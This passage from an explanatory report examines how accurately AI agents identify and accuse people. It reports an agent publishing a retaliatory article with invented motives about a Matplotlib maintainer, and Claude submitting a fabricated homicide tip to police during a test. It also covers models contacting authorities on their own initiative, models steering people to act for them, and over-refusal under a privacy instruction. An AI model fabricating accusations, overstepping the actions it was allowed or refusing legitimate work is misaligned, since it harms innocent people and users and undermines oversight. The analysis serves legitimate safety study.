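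The agent correctly named 18 of the 25 identifiable volunteers and gave none of them a wrong name. Of the 16 volunteers who were not identifiable, it gave no name for 14, named a wrong person for one and picked a wrong household for another. One wrong name among 16 people makes F about 6%, close to the assumed 7.4%, but with so few people the true rate could be from below 1% to about 30%. If the rates in this experiment held elsewhere, precision would be about 56% at a base rate of 10% and 10% at a base rate of 1%.

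These are good results for a system built to stop when its evidence is weak. For instance, it could stop if the home was in a large block of flats, and it looked for a second source before settling on a name. This caution led to two of its seven misses, in which the agent had found the right person but decided that it could not be sure.

Real attempts to identify people can have very low base rates. The European Commission has ordered Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search records with competitors. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) used language models for much of the work of trying to find the searches of 98,501 named people, many of them speakers at public events. They started with names and looked for matching searches, which is the reverse of the usual task. Alphabet paid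 for the study and its staff checked the proposed matches, but the company did not design the attacks.

The researchers found searches by about 93 of the people, or 0.094%. With so few to find, a system that wrongly matched one person in 1,000 would have produced about as many wrong matches as right ones. d'Entremont and colleagues warn that unverified matches "can be optimistically misleading".

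Britain's Office for National Statistics asked its own staff to try to identify people in data from the 2021 census. Thirty took part and made 81 claims, of which 40 (49%) were correct. This precision is not directly comparable with an agent's, because the evidence was different and most claims were about the staff's friends and relatives. But the test shows that people who know their answers will be checked can still be wrong about half the time.

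### Can a strict threshold solve the problem?

Lermen and colleagues argue that identification can still work when matches are extremely rare, if the threshold is strict enough. In the test that matched older Reddit posts to newer ones, they added about 5,000 people who had no match in the pool. They calculated from the results that the system could keep 90% precision and still find 9% of the people who had a match, even if only one query in 10,000 had one.

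A million such queries would include 100 people with a match, and the system would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could give only one wrong name, so F would have to be about one in a million.

A sample of 5,000 people is too small to establish a rate that low. One wrong name among them would put F at 0.02%, about 200 times too high, so the result is possible only if the system named none of them at the chosen threshold. Even then, seeing no errors would be consistent with a true F of up to about 0.06%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, a million queries would produce about 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones, a precision of about 1.5%.

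The paper's appendix derives the formula and repeats the calculation for 99% precision, but it gives neither the value of F nor a margin of error. The recall curve levels off at about 9% as matches become rarer, as it would if the measured F were zero, because the base rate then cancels out of the formula. Showing that the true F is below one in a million would require testing about three million unmatched people without a single error.

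The test still supports a more modest claim. If F is no higher than 0.06% and wrong names for people who have a match are negligible, a system with 9% recall would have a precision of at least 94% when one query in ten has a match, and about 60% when one in 100 does. A strict threshold is therefore valuable, but nobody has shown that it can make a search reliable when almost nobody has a match. The researchers call their conclusion a conjecture, and it applies to the matching system, not to the agent that searches the web.

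### Identifying people during other tasks

An agent may also identify someone without being asked to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called InferLink to measure how often this happens. Each item has a table of ten identified people and a table of ten anonymous people, with exactly one person appearing in both. That person's two records share no name or identifying number, but some details match, such as the hours they work or how often they return goods.

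The researchers varied what the user wanted. In one example, a company asks whether customers who write reviews spend more. Answering this requires both tables but not the identity of any reviewer. Claude 4.5 nevertheless linked the anonymous record to the right person in 77% of such tasks, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 did so in 40% and 13%. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, the rates rose to 92%, 48% and 85%. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

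Identifying someone in passing is risky because nobody expects it. The manager who asked about spending might receive a report that also names a customer as the author of an angry anonymous review, and would have no particular reason to check whether the name was right.

Ko and colleagues then added an instruction not to link records or identify anyone. The usefulness score measures how well the model completed the rest of its task, with 1 as the maximum.

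| Request | Model | Linked the person, without → with instruction | Usefulness, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find a particular customer | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| Find a particular customer | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
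| Find a particular customer | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

For ordinary analysis, the instruction prevented most links and reduced usefulness modestly. When the user was looking for a particular customer, Claude 4.5 often refused legitimate parts of the work as well, and its usefulness fell by more than half. GPT-5 also stopped linking almost entirely but lost little usefulness, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model.

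InferLink can't measure how often an agent would accuse the wrong person. Every item contains one true match and no near-duplicates, so an agent could do very well by always pairing the two most similar records. Measuring false accusations would require some pairs of tables with nobody in common and others with similar records that belong to different people.

A benchmark of this kind can even penalise caution. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave agents a few noisy film ratings and asked which of 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers the ratings came from. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right customer 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 only 53%. The researchers found that Claude often didn't choose between several plausible candidates. The test counted this as a failure, the same as a wrong answer, although it would be better than naming the wrong person if the agent were looking for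 a suspect.

### Wrong names despite an instruction

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a larger test, shows how a privacy instruction affects wrong identifications. Wen and Li started with 822 people who had answered questions about their lives on a Reddit forum. For each person, a language model wrote a fictional interview that hinted at real facts about them without giving a name. Wen and Li then asked 15 combinations of models and settings, most with web search, to identify the speakers. The five best combinations found the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews.

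Wen and Li repeated the test on 143 of the interviews with 12 of the combinations, adding an instruction not to identify anyone. Out of 1,716 attempts, the number that produced the right name fell from about 1,290 to 370. Another 357 attempts produced only wrong names, compared with at most 427 without the instruction, since all the others had included the right name. The instruction prevented more than 70% of the correct identifications but at most a sixth of the false ones.

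Most of the models that kept guessing despite the privacy instruction guessed badly. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was an exception. It named someone in 72 interviews, and its guesses included the right name every time. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 Mini, working without web search, named someone in 122 interviews and was right in nine. Adding a privacy instruction to a weak model may therefore protect very few innocent people.

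Of the answers that named nobody, 58% still described the person's distinguishing details, such as their occupation or employer. A reader could search for those details and find a name, possibly the wrong one.

### Namesakes and contrary evidence

*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five language models on five pairs of different people whose names look identical in records of the Mongol empire. No model got any of the pairs right from the names alone. Given more evidence, such as dates and family ties, one model told four of the pairs apart and abstained on the fifth. With only a name, the right response is to abstain, because even a more capable model can't get the missing information from the name.

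Extra evidence can also mislead an agent when two people work with the same colleagues. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport researchers, asked two Claude models whether 372 pairs of similar author names belonged to the same people. Both models matched the same seven pairs with high confidence. Six matches were correct, but the seventh was between two Korean researchers with different given names who had worked with the same colleagues. Comparing the models' answers did not reveal the mistake because both had relied on the shared colleagues as evidence.

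Once an agent has chosen the wrong person, careful research makes its answer look better supported, but the answer is still wrong. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes how one wrong profile in a dossier on a scholar carries over into every publication, grant and summary that follows. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) describes a search agent that was supposed to identify the songwriter Ben Peters. It made an early mistake, collected consistent evidence about a Hall of Fame induction and answered Taylor Swift.

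Sometimes the clues fit more than one person. *Bathys* (2026) examined a benchmark question about an unnamed actor. The official answer was Rishi Kapoor, but the *Bathys* reviewers found that Matthew Modine also fit. Anyone who stopped at the first match would have missed the second. This is more likely with some occupations. In Wen and Li's test, the names that agents gave with high confidence were right 90% of the time for professors but only 48% for actors. A professor's employer and publications usually point to one person, while actors share their credits with the rest of the cast.

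Agents can also explain away evidence against a candidate. Wen and Li replaced some true details in the interviews with false ones. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%, but several agents noticed the contradictions, blamed them on transcription errors and kept their original candidate. They were right to do so, because the candidate really was the speaker. If the candidate had been the wrong person, the same reasoning would have led the agents to dismiss the best evidence in that person's favour, as the crowd dismissed Sunil Tripathi's height.

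In some runs, the correct person appeared in the search results but the agent gave a different answer. In 82% of those cases, it named another specific person instead of leaving the answer open.

### Invented facts about the right person

All of these experiments scored agents only on whether they named the right person. An agent that correctly identified a Hacker News user and then invented a fraud conviction for that person would still have counted as a success. The experiments therefore don't measure how often agents invent accusations about people they have correctly identified.

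The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* takes its 4% hallucination rate from a test by Allam, whose system searched a private, curated collection of documents. The same system scored 92% for factual accuracy, which suggests that some of its mistakes were misreadings or outdated facts rather than inventions. Neither figure measures how many errors were about people or how damaging they were. To test an agent on the open web, researchers would have to check each statement in its report against the person's real history, which takes much longer than comparing two names.

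### Stated confidence and real accuracy

An agent's confidence is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Web agents have often been far too confident. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested two models on questions whose answers are hard to find online. When the models reported 90% to 94% confidence, even the better one was right only 53% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate.

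Confidence scores are still useful for ranking answers. In *BrowseConf*, answers with less than 70% confidence were almost never right, while those above 95% were right more than twice as often as average. An operator can use such scores to decide which names to discard or check first, but shouldn't present a score of 90% to readers as a 90% chance that the agent has found the right person.

Newer agents were better at judging their own identifications. For the six strongest combinations that Wen and Li tested, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the agents rated "High" or "Very High" in confidence. Showing only those high-confidence names would therefore remove most of the wrong ones.

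The same label can be more reliable from one model than from another, however. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated a name "High", it was right 44% of the time, compared with 97% for "Very High". A label can also become less reliable when an agent loses a tool. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash rated a name "Very High", it was right 99% of the time with web search and 55% without it. An operator who sets a threshold for one model should test it again after changing the model or its tools.

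*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that search agents became better calibrated when training rewarded accurate confidence as well as correct answers, and their accuracy remained competitive. But *DualStake* (2026) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to calibration in agents that carry out long searches.

How often even a well-calibrated agent is right depends on the share of people it is asked about who can be found. Every interview in Wen and Li's test was about a real person with a page on the web. At its most thorough setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was right about 94% of the time when it gave a name with high confidence. If it gave wrong names with high confidence just as often when the person couldn't be found, its high-confidence answers would be right about 61% of the time when only one person in ten could be found, and about 14% when only one in 100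 could. To give users a figure they can rely on, an operator has to calibrate the agent on the kinds of requests it will receive, including requests about people it can't find.

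## Agents that published an attack on a developer and sent police a false tip

At best, a confidence score measures whether an agent has found the right person. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a software developer. His identity was never in doubt, but the agent made up the motives it accused him of. In July, another agent sent Philadelphia police a made-up sighting in a real murder case. Both agents could send their writing to strangers before anyone had read it.

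### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change to its code, and the maintainers accept or reject it. In February an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to make Matplotlib slightly faster. Simon Willison (2026), who blogged about the case, noticed signs that the account ran on OpenClaw, software for agents that work largely unattended.

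Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to an article about him on its own website. Jonas, a blogger, says the article was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had gone through Shambaugh's earlier contributions and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy and selfishness. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's central claim, that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

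Shambaugh gave his account in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database has archived. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code to limit the work for its volunteers. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners. He had found the possible speed-up himself and spent longer writing it up for a newcomer than making the change would have taken.

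| Claim in the agent's article | What is known |
|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the proposal | True |
| He did so because he had decided to keep AI agents out | Misleading, because the project had a general policy and the task was for beginners |
| Nothing was wrong with the code | Doubtful, because the maintainers later judged the speed-up too fragile and too dependent on the machine |
| His past contributions made him a hypocrite | The contributions were real, but they don't show hypocrisy |
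| He was insecure and protecting a "fiefdom" | Unfounded |

Shambaugh says the agent's posts also contained "obvious factual hallucinations". *Attacked by a Bot*, from the newsletter aithreatwatch, likewise describes a mix of real information and false claims, including an accusation of discrimination.

The claims about motive are harder to check than an invented fact. A reader who looked up the closed proposal and Shambaugh's contributions would have found both, but neither could show why he had acted. The limited evidence suggested that he wasn't guarding his territory, since a maintainer doing that would be unlikely to leave his own discovery for a beginner to finish. The agent could have asked him for his reasons in the discussion where it posted the link.

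Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to its article but not to his reply or the full discussion. This is plausible because the article left out the reasons for his decision, just as the side-by-side pictures of Sunil Tripathi left out his height.

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't fear that an obsessive stranger was after him, and he had time to draft a detailed reply the same day. Someone who found such an article months later, after losing a job offer, would be much worse off.

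### How much the operator controlled

At first, nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which an impostor couldn't do. The agent's name was unlikely to identify the operator, since a commenter on Shambaugh's site, The Shamblog, traced the name and profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who died in 1943.

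The operator came forward about six days after the article appeared, in an anonymous post on the agent's own website. The post showed that its author controlled the site but didn't identify them. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

In the statement, which a later post in the AI Incident Database quotes, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and propose the fixes. They had also told it to run a website and blog often about its work, so that they could follow its progress without getting messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

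The operator denied ordering the attack and said they had not read the article before the agent posted it. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional". The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but probably left out a "not", since the clause otherwise contradicts the rest of the statement.

If this account is true, the agent needed no further permission to publish an article about a named person. Its operator was using a public website as a work log, and the agent published the attack there the same way it would publish a report on a bug fix.

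OpenClaw agents also have a "soul document", a text file that describes their personality. The version the operator shared described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". It prohibited being an "asshole" and leaking private information, then added "Everything else is fair game". It contained no order to retaliate and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

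Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the article without the operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator ordered it or let it happen, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat. He had studied the case closely, but he was the article's target and couldn't inspect the operator's machine.

The best evidence that the agent acted autonomously is the account's activity. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the article eight hours into that period, and an apology followed before the period ended. The researched posts of about 1,000 words appeared too quickly for a person to have written them by hand. Software was therefore very likely running the account, but the operator could have sent it a one-line instruction at any time.

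The operator's account is open to doubt because they had an interest in playing down their own part and could have made up the soul document. They may also have wanted attention. 404 Media points out that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of human activity passing as AI behaviour. Somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun within hours of the story spreading, although Shambaugh thinks outsiders were probably responsible.

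It is also unclear who wrote the soul document. OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to edit the file, and the operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. If the agent added that line, someone who had approved the original instructions would not have seen it. But the misspelled line "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a person's work.

Answering these questions would help decide who was to blame, and perhaps who could be sued, but it would make little difference to a stranger who believed the article.

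### Quotations that Shambaugh never wrote

Ars Technica, a technology news site, then reported on the affair and attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had not written. One was a warning that inaccurate content about a person "can become part of a persistent public record".

Shambaugh noted in an update to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the site had admitted that AI fabricated the quotations. He guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot to collect quotations or write the piece, and that it made up quotations when it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI scrapers. A chatbot that can't load a page should report that, which is a form of abstention.

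The false quotations were hard to notice because they accused nobody and sounded like things Shambaugh might have said, but searching his blog for the exact words would have shown within seconds that they were false. A research agent that later collected his views could have repeated the quotations and cited Ars Technica, and its readers would have found them in a respectable publication.

Ars Technica withdrew the article, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. The site wrote in its retraction that the story "did not meet our standards", which led some readers to doubt the original story about the agent. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what was wrong with it. He still saw the episode as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. He could not hold an anonymous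 operator accountable in the same way.

### The false sighting in Philadelphia

The second agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was running in a test by Anthropic. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several cases, including this one, in which Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done. The agent was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages".

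At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street mentioned on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page gave no description of the killer. The model asked police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

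The tip was false evidence that put an unknown person near a real street at the time of a real killing. It didn't name or describe anyone, so it wasn't a misidentification. But if detectives had believed it, they might have searched for the unknown person or taken more interest in people who lived nearby.

Police said their system flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it for investigation, but did not explain why. The empty contact fields may have contributed, in which case a more complete false tip might have reached investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the department credited its human-review safeguards with limiting the damage. But the department also said that no person had reviewed the tip, so the case doesn't show whether a detective would have recognised it as false.

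Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing old test transcripts, 72 days after the model sent it, and ended the test that day. Police say they learned of the finding nine days later, on 7 October. In its report, Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says it shared the finding once its technical review was complete. The department called the delay "unacceptable". If the tip had reached detectives, they could have worked on it for more than eleven weeks without being warned that it was false.

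Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, typing in personal data, buying anything or making "destructive" submissions, but not from submitting forms in general. The ban on destructive submissions, like the limits in Rathbun's soul document, left the model to work out which actions would hurt someone. A ban on submitting any form would have been easier for the model to follow and for software to enforce.

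The company says Claude appeared to be "only producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. This explanation fits the message's vague wording and the fact that Claude had nothing to gain from deceiving the police. But the officers had no way to know that the message was an example. The department complained that an AI system had presented invented information as though it came from someone who knew about a homicide.

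Anthropic also describes most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This doesn't describe the Philadelphia case well, because nothing had blocked the model. Training Claude to stop when it meets an obstacle might not prevent it from inventing a witness in a case like this.

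Even a specific instruction can fail. In another test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted the form by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. Novaknown also reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, and that the department processed none of them. An instruction to stop before submitting works only if the agent knows which click submits the form, but a technical block or required human approval doesn't depend on that.

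After these discoveries, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It said new tooling had blocked every case in the report in tests. Blocking them is a useful minimum, but the engineers knew those cases in advance, so the result is weak evidence of how the tooling would handle mistakes nobody has seen yet. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and argued that it showed the need for independent verification.

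### Testing whether agents report suspected crimes

The model in Philadelphia had no reason to suspect anyone. Researchers have also studied models that find apparent wrongdoing while doing other work and try to alert the authorities. The subject drew attention in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The model's *System Card* (2025) included Anthropic's first detailed alignment assessment, which covered many ways a model's behaviour might depart from its developers' intentions.

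O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* reports that Anthropic's models sometimes tried to contact the police or took other action when users asked them to do something that might be illegal. Other researchers reproduced the behaviour with Claude and other models. According to the commentary, no such case was known outside research, although the system card raised the possibility.

Taking away an agent's tools for sending messages would not necessarily prevent it from making an accusation, because it could steer a person into sending one. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic lists "coaching a human proxy" among the failures it wants developers to measure, alongside altering records and hiding a change to code. It describes steering a human coworker as one way a model can pursue its own motivation against a user's instructions.

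A test in which the crime is real can show how readily a model reports, but not how often it would report an innocent person. Measuring that requires scenarios that look suspicious but have an innocent explanation. Suppose an agent is checking a hospital's accounts and finds $200,000 in payments to a company owned by the finance director's wife. In one version of the test, the director is stealing. In the other, the board knew about the connection and approved the contract, and the minutes are in a folder the agent hasn't opened. The agent's false report rate is the share of runs of the second version in which it accuses the director.

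Researchers could then change one detail at a time, such as telling the agent to act boldly, giving it a compliance officer to consult, or putting the minutes where it is likely to find them. Reports from an agent that opened the minutes before accusing anyone would deserve more trust than reports from one that wrote to the police after seeing the first payment.

Serious fraud is rare, so the base rate matters here as it does when agents identify people. Suppose agents check the accounts of 100,000 organisations, of which 100 are hiding a serious fraud. If the agents report 80% of the frauds and wrongly report 1% of the honest organisations, they will make 80 correct reports and 999 false ones, so about 93% of the reports will be false. For even half the reports to be correct, the agents could wrongly report no more than about one in 1,250 honest organisations. To show a rate that low with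 95% confidence, testers would have to run the agents through roughly 3,700 innocent scenarios without a single false report.

### Should agents be able to report serious harm?

The case for reporting is clearest when the finance director is the thief and also gave the agent the task. Telling the user would then only warn the thief. A human bookkeeper who found the payments could go to the board or the police, and many people would think less of one who kept quiet. The agent may also be the only one to have read every invoice. If it can tell only the user, the theft may continue and harm patients, who are as innocent as a wrongly accused director would be.

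A report to police is also only a lead. Police can demand bank records and interview witnesses, which an agent can't do, and in Providence they had a team to follow up each tip. On this view, an agent should pass on what it has found and let people with more information decide what it means.

But the people who receive a lead don't always check it. Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail before anyone checked a face recognition match against her bank records. An agent's report could be more persuasive than a match score because it can describe the payments and the family connection and add a motive, all in fluent prose. The article about Shambaugh persuaded people by combining real events with an invented motive.

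The agent also has less information than the human bookkeeper, who might remember the board discussing the contract or could ask a colleague. If thousands of organisations use the same model, the same misreading can produce accusations at many of them. Somebody with a grudge could also put forged invoices in the folder for the agent to find, and the accusation would then seem to come from a neutral auditor.

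These objections are strongest when an agent contacts the police or the press directly, and weaker when it sends its findings to someone who can check them. An operator who doesn't know how often an agent reports innocent people shouldn't let it contact the police or the press. The hospital could choose someone outside the finance department in advance, such as the head of its audit committee, and let the agent write only to that person. The message should list the payments and say who owns the company, without calling the payments theft. The committee head could then quickly check the minutes, and an innocent director might never need to know that the agent had raised a question.

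This arrangement would be too slow if someone were about to die. If a hospital's records showed that a patient was about to receive ten times the safe dose of a drug, the agent should alert the ward immediately. It could do so without accusing anybody, and if it was wrong, a nurse would lose only a minute checking the chart.

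## How professional investigators verify an identity

In the hospital example, one folder of minutes could clear the finance director. Investigators rarely have a single document that settles a case, so several professions have written rules for weighing weaker evidence and deciding when to name someone.

The Berkeley Protocol gives detailed rules of this kind for online material. OHCHR and Berkeley's Human Rights Center released an advance version in 2020 after more than 150 consultations, and OHCHR published the formal version in 2022. It is mainly for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses, whose findings may end up in court, but OHCHR also lists media outlets among its users. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that the Protocol "doesn't work for journalists" because it mostly addresses international investigations. Much of the Protocol's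 advice would still have helped the people who misidentified Sunil Tripathi and Mustapha Kharbouch.

### The Berkeley Protocol's six phases

The Protocol divides an investigation into online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators repeat the cycle whenever a new fact raises a new question.

Investigators begin an inquiry by writing down their question and listing what they know, what they assume and what they don't know. In the case of the scraped car, the doorbell camera's owner knows half the number plate but only assumes that the driver lives on the street. OHCHR also suggests working out early what would count as incriminating and exonerating information. Investigators should test several hypotheses without favouring any. They should also repeat their searches with different terms and search engines, because results can depend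 on the user's device, location and search history.

In the preliminary assessment, investigators decide whether to keep what they have found by asking if it is relevant, if it seems reliable and if it might soon disappear. They should collect personal data only for a purpose they can state, so downloading the social media history of everyone who owns a silver hatchback would be hard to justify. OHCHR generally prefers people to collect items one at a time but accepts bulk automated collection in some cases.

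For material that may go to court, investigators should at least save the web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the whole page. They should also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They keep one copy untouched, work on another and record everyone who has handled the evidence. These steps let somebody else check what the investigators saw, but they don't prove that an accusation is true. Copies like these would have preserved the posts that some accusers deleted after the Brown shooting.

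Verification covers the source, the file and its content. Investigators trace a claim to what OHCHR prefers to call the "first copy found online", because someone may have removed the original. An earlier copy may also have circulated in private messages. Investigators check whether the claim fits the poster's other posts, whether the poster has an interest in the outcome and how soon after the event the claim was written. Specific claims, such as John's about a grey Nissan with Florida plates, are more useful because they are easier to disprove. The file may contain a date or location, though social media platforms often remove these details. Investigators can also compare the content with weather records, maps and the length of shadows.

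OHCHR asks for "special caution" when investigators identify a person by physical features. It says that methods such as face recognition and gait analysis usually require a trained forensic expert. The X users who claimed that Kharbouch walked like the gunman were attempting gait analysis without that training.

The Protocol also protects people under suspicion. Investigators must consider the safety of "those accused" as well as witnesses and survivors. If they make a mistake, they should correct it or report it to someone who can limit the harm. One passage says that investigators should include personally identifiable information in their analysis only if the people concerned have consented. Read literally, this would stop investigators from naming any suspect who objected, which is unlikely to be the intended meaning in a guide for war crimes investigators.

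The strength of evidence an investigator needs depends on the investigation's purpose, such as a criminal trial or a civil lawsuit. No court sets that threshold for a research agent answering a stranger's question, so its operator has to choose one.

### How Bellingcat identified Vadim Krasikov

In August 2019 a man on a bicycle shot dead Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a Chechen dissident, in a Berlin park. Police soon caught the killer, whose Russian passport gave his name as Vadim Sokolov. Bellingcat, an investigative group known for using online evidence, investigated him with *Der Spiegel* and two other outlets. According to Bellingcat (2021), the investigators took less than a week to show that he had travelled under a false name.

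Within hours of the first report, an anonymous source told Bellingcat that the man was Vladimir Stepanov, a former St Petersburg police officer serving a 24-year sentence for his part in two contract killings. Stepanov was about the right age, had the same initials as Sokolov and looked strikingly like him. An online crowd might have stopped there. Bellingcat's *New Evidence Links Russian State to Berlin Assassination* (2019) describes how the team spent weeks testing the tip:

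- **Photographs.** The team got Stepanov's passport photographs from a source with access to Russia's passport database, but could not tell whether they showed the same man. It sent them to Hassan Ugail, a face recognition specialist at the University of Bradford, who concluded that they did not.
- **People who knew him.** Two former police officers who had been in prison with Stepanov recognised him in the passport photographs, but did not recognise the man in Berlin. One said that Stepanov had never had tattoos, whereas German police sources said the arrested man had them on both arms.
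- **His whereabouts.** An officer at Stepanov's prison said in mid-September that he was still there, and photographed him in the courtyard. The team compared the courtyard with public footage of the prison and checked the date stored in the photograph.

His whereabouts were the best evidence because he could not have been in a Russian prison and a German one at the same time. Timecards and bank records later cleared Jalil Richardson and Angela Lipps by showing that they were elsewhere.

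On 26 September the *New York Times* reported the tip without endorsing it. A Western intelligence agency thought the tip credible, and a face comparison commissioned by the newspaper supported it. Bellingcat published its rejection of the tip the next day. It suspected that the comparison had gone wrong because it used a courtroom photograph that showed only part of Stepanov's face, turned away from the camera. The team also considered whether the tip was a trap, since Russia could have produced Stepanov to discredit anyone who accused him. Bellingcat told readers that it still didn't know who the killer was.

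On 3 December, Bellingcat's *Identifying The Berlin Bicycle Assassin* (2019) named the suspected assassin as Vadim Krasikov, whom Russian police had once wanted for the murder of a businessman in Moscow.

| Step | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Sokolov" was an invented identity | He was missing from thousands of leaked databases and got his first tax number six days before applying for a visa | Showed only who the man was not |
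| Russia had wanted Krasikov for a similar killing | Archived police records showed a search for him in 2014, and three European police sources confirmed an Interpol notice | Two killers can both use a bicycle |
| The man in Berlin was Krasikov | His visa photograph matched the Interpol photograph and an old driving licence | Faces had already produced one false match |

Face matching was more useful for identifying Krasikov than Stepanov because the photographs were better and other evidence also pointed to Krasikov. But the article does not explain how the team first came across Krasikov's name, so readers can't tell how many other people the team had considered.

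*Der Spiegel* reported that German authorities had also matched the killer to a Russian named in a withdrawn Interpol notice. Bellingcat said it reached its conclusion independently, but both identifications relied at least partly on information that Russia had sent to Interpol. If Russia had attached the wrong photograph to the notice, both could have been wrong. The driving licence, which came from a different archive, gave Bellingcat some protection against such an error.

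Bellingcat also found that Russia had removed almost every record of Krasikov from its current databases. Kharbouch's accusers had similarly treated his missing web pages as a sign of guilt. Bellingcat had a stronger basis for its inference because it held archived copies of the deleted records, and it used the deletions mainly to argue that the Russian state was involved.

Krasikov's phone stayed active after his arrest. Bellingcat's later article *Berlin Assassination* (2021) proposed as a "working hypothesis" that his wife was using it, and cited location data showing that the phone stayed near the couple's home and sometimes moved with her own phone. Readers could distinguish the data from the guesswork.

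The suspect always said he was Sokolov, according to New Lines Magazine's *Berlin Murder Suspect's New Ties to Russian Security Services*. Family photographs that emerged around the start of his trial showed Krasikov with the same tattoo and scar as the man in custody. In December 2021 a Berlin court found that he had killed on behalf of the Russian state and sentenced him to life. He returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, and the Kremlin then acknowledged that he had served in the FSB, Russia's security service.

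A research agent could not have done most of this on the open web. The leaked files and the passport database fall outside OHCHR's definition of open source. The best evidence against the Stepanov tip came from people who agreed to talk to a reporter, including a prison officer who took a considerable risk.

### When newsrooms name a suspect

Once journalists know who a suspect is, they still have to decide whether to publish the name, as the *Star Tribune* did with Jonathan Ross. Customs differ between countries. *The largest news agency in the US changes crime reporting practices* (Patterson and Fullerton, 2021) drew on interviews with nearly 200 reporters and media experts in ten countries. It found that German, Dutch and Swedish journalists normally withhold the full names even of people convicted of crimes, except for some public figures and especially important cases.

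American newsrooms name suspects more readily, but the Associated Press no longer names them in stories about minor crimes. It also leaves out police photographs and links to other reports that name the person (*Why we're no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories*). AP still names suspects in serious cases such as murder, partly because the public may need to know for its own safety.

In its style guide, quoted by Gateway Journalism Review, the agency tells reporters considering whether to cover an arrest to ask themselves, "Will I follow this case until the end?" If they won't, they may never learn that prosecutors dropped the charges, which took more than a year in Richardson's case. A research agent that writes one report and stops will leave the accusation uncorrected unless its operator has it check the case again.

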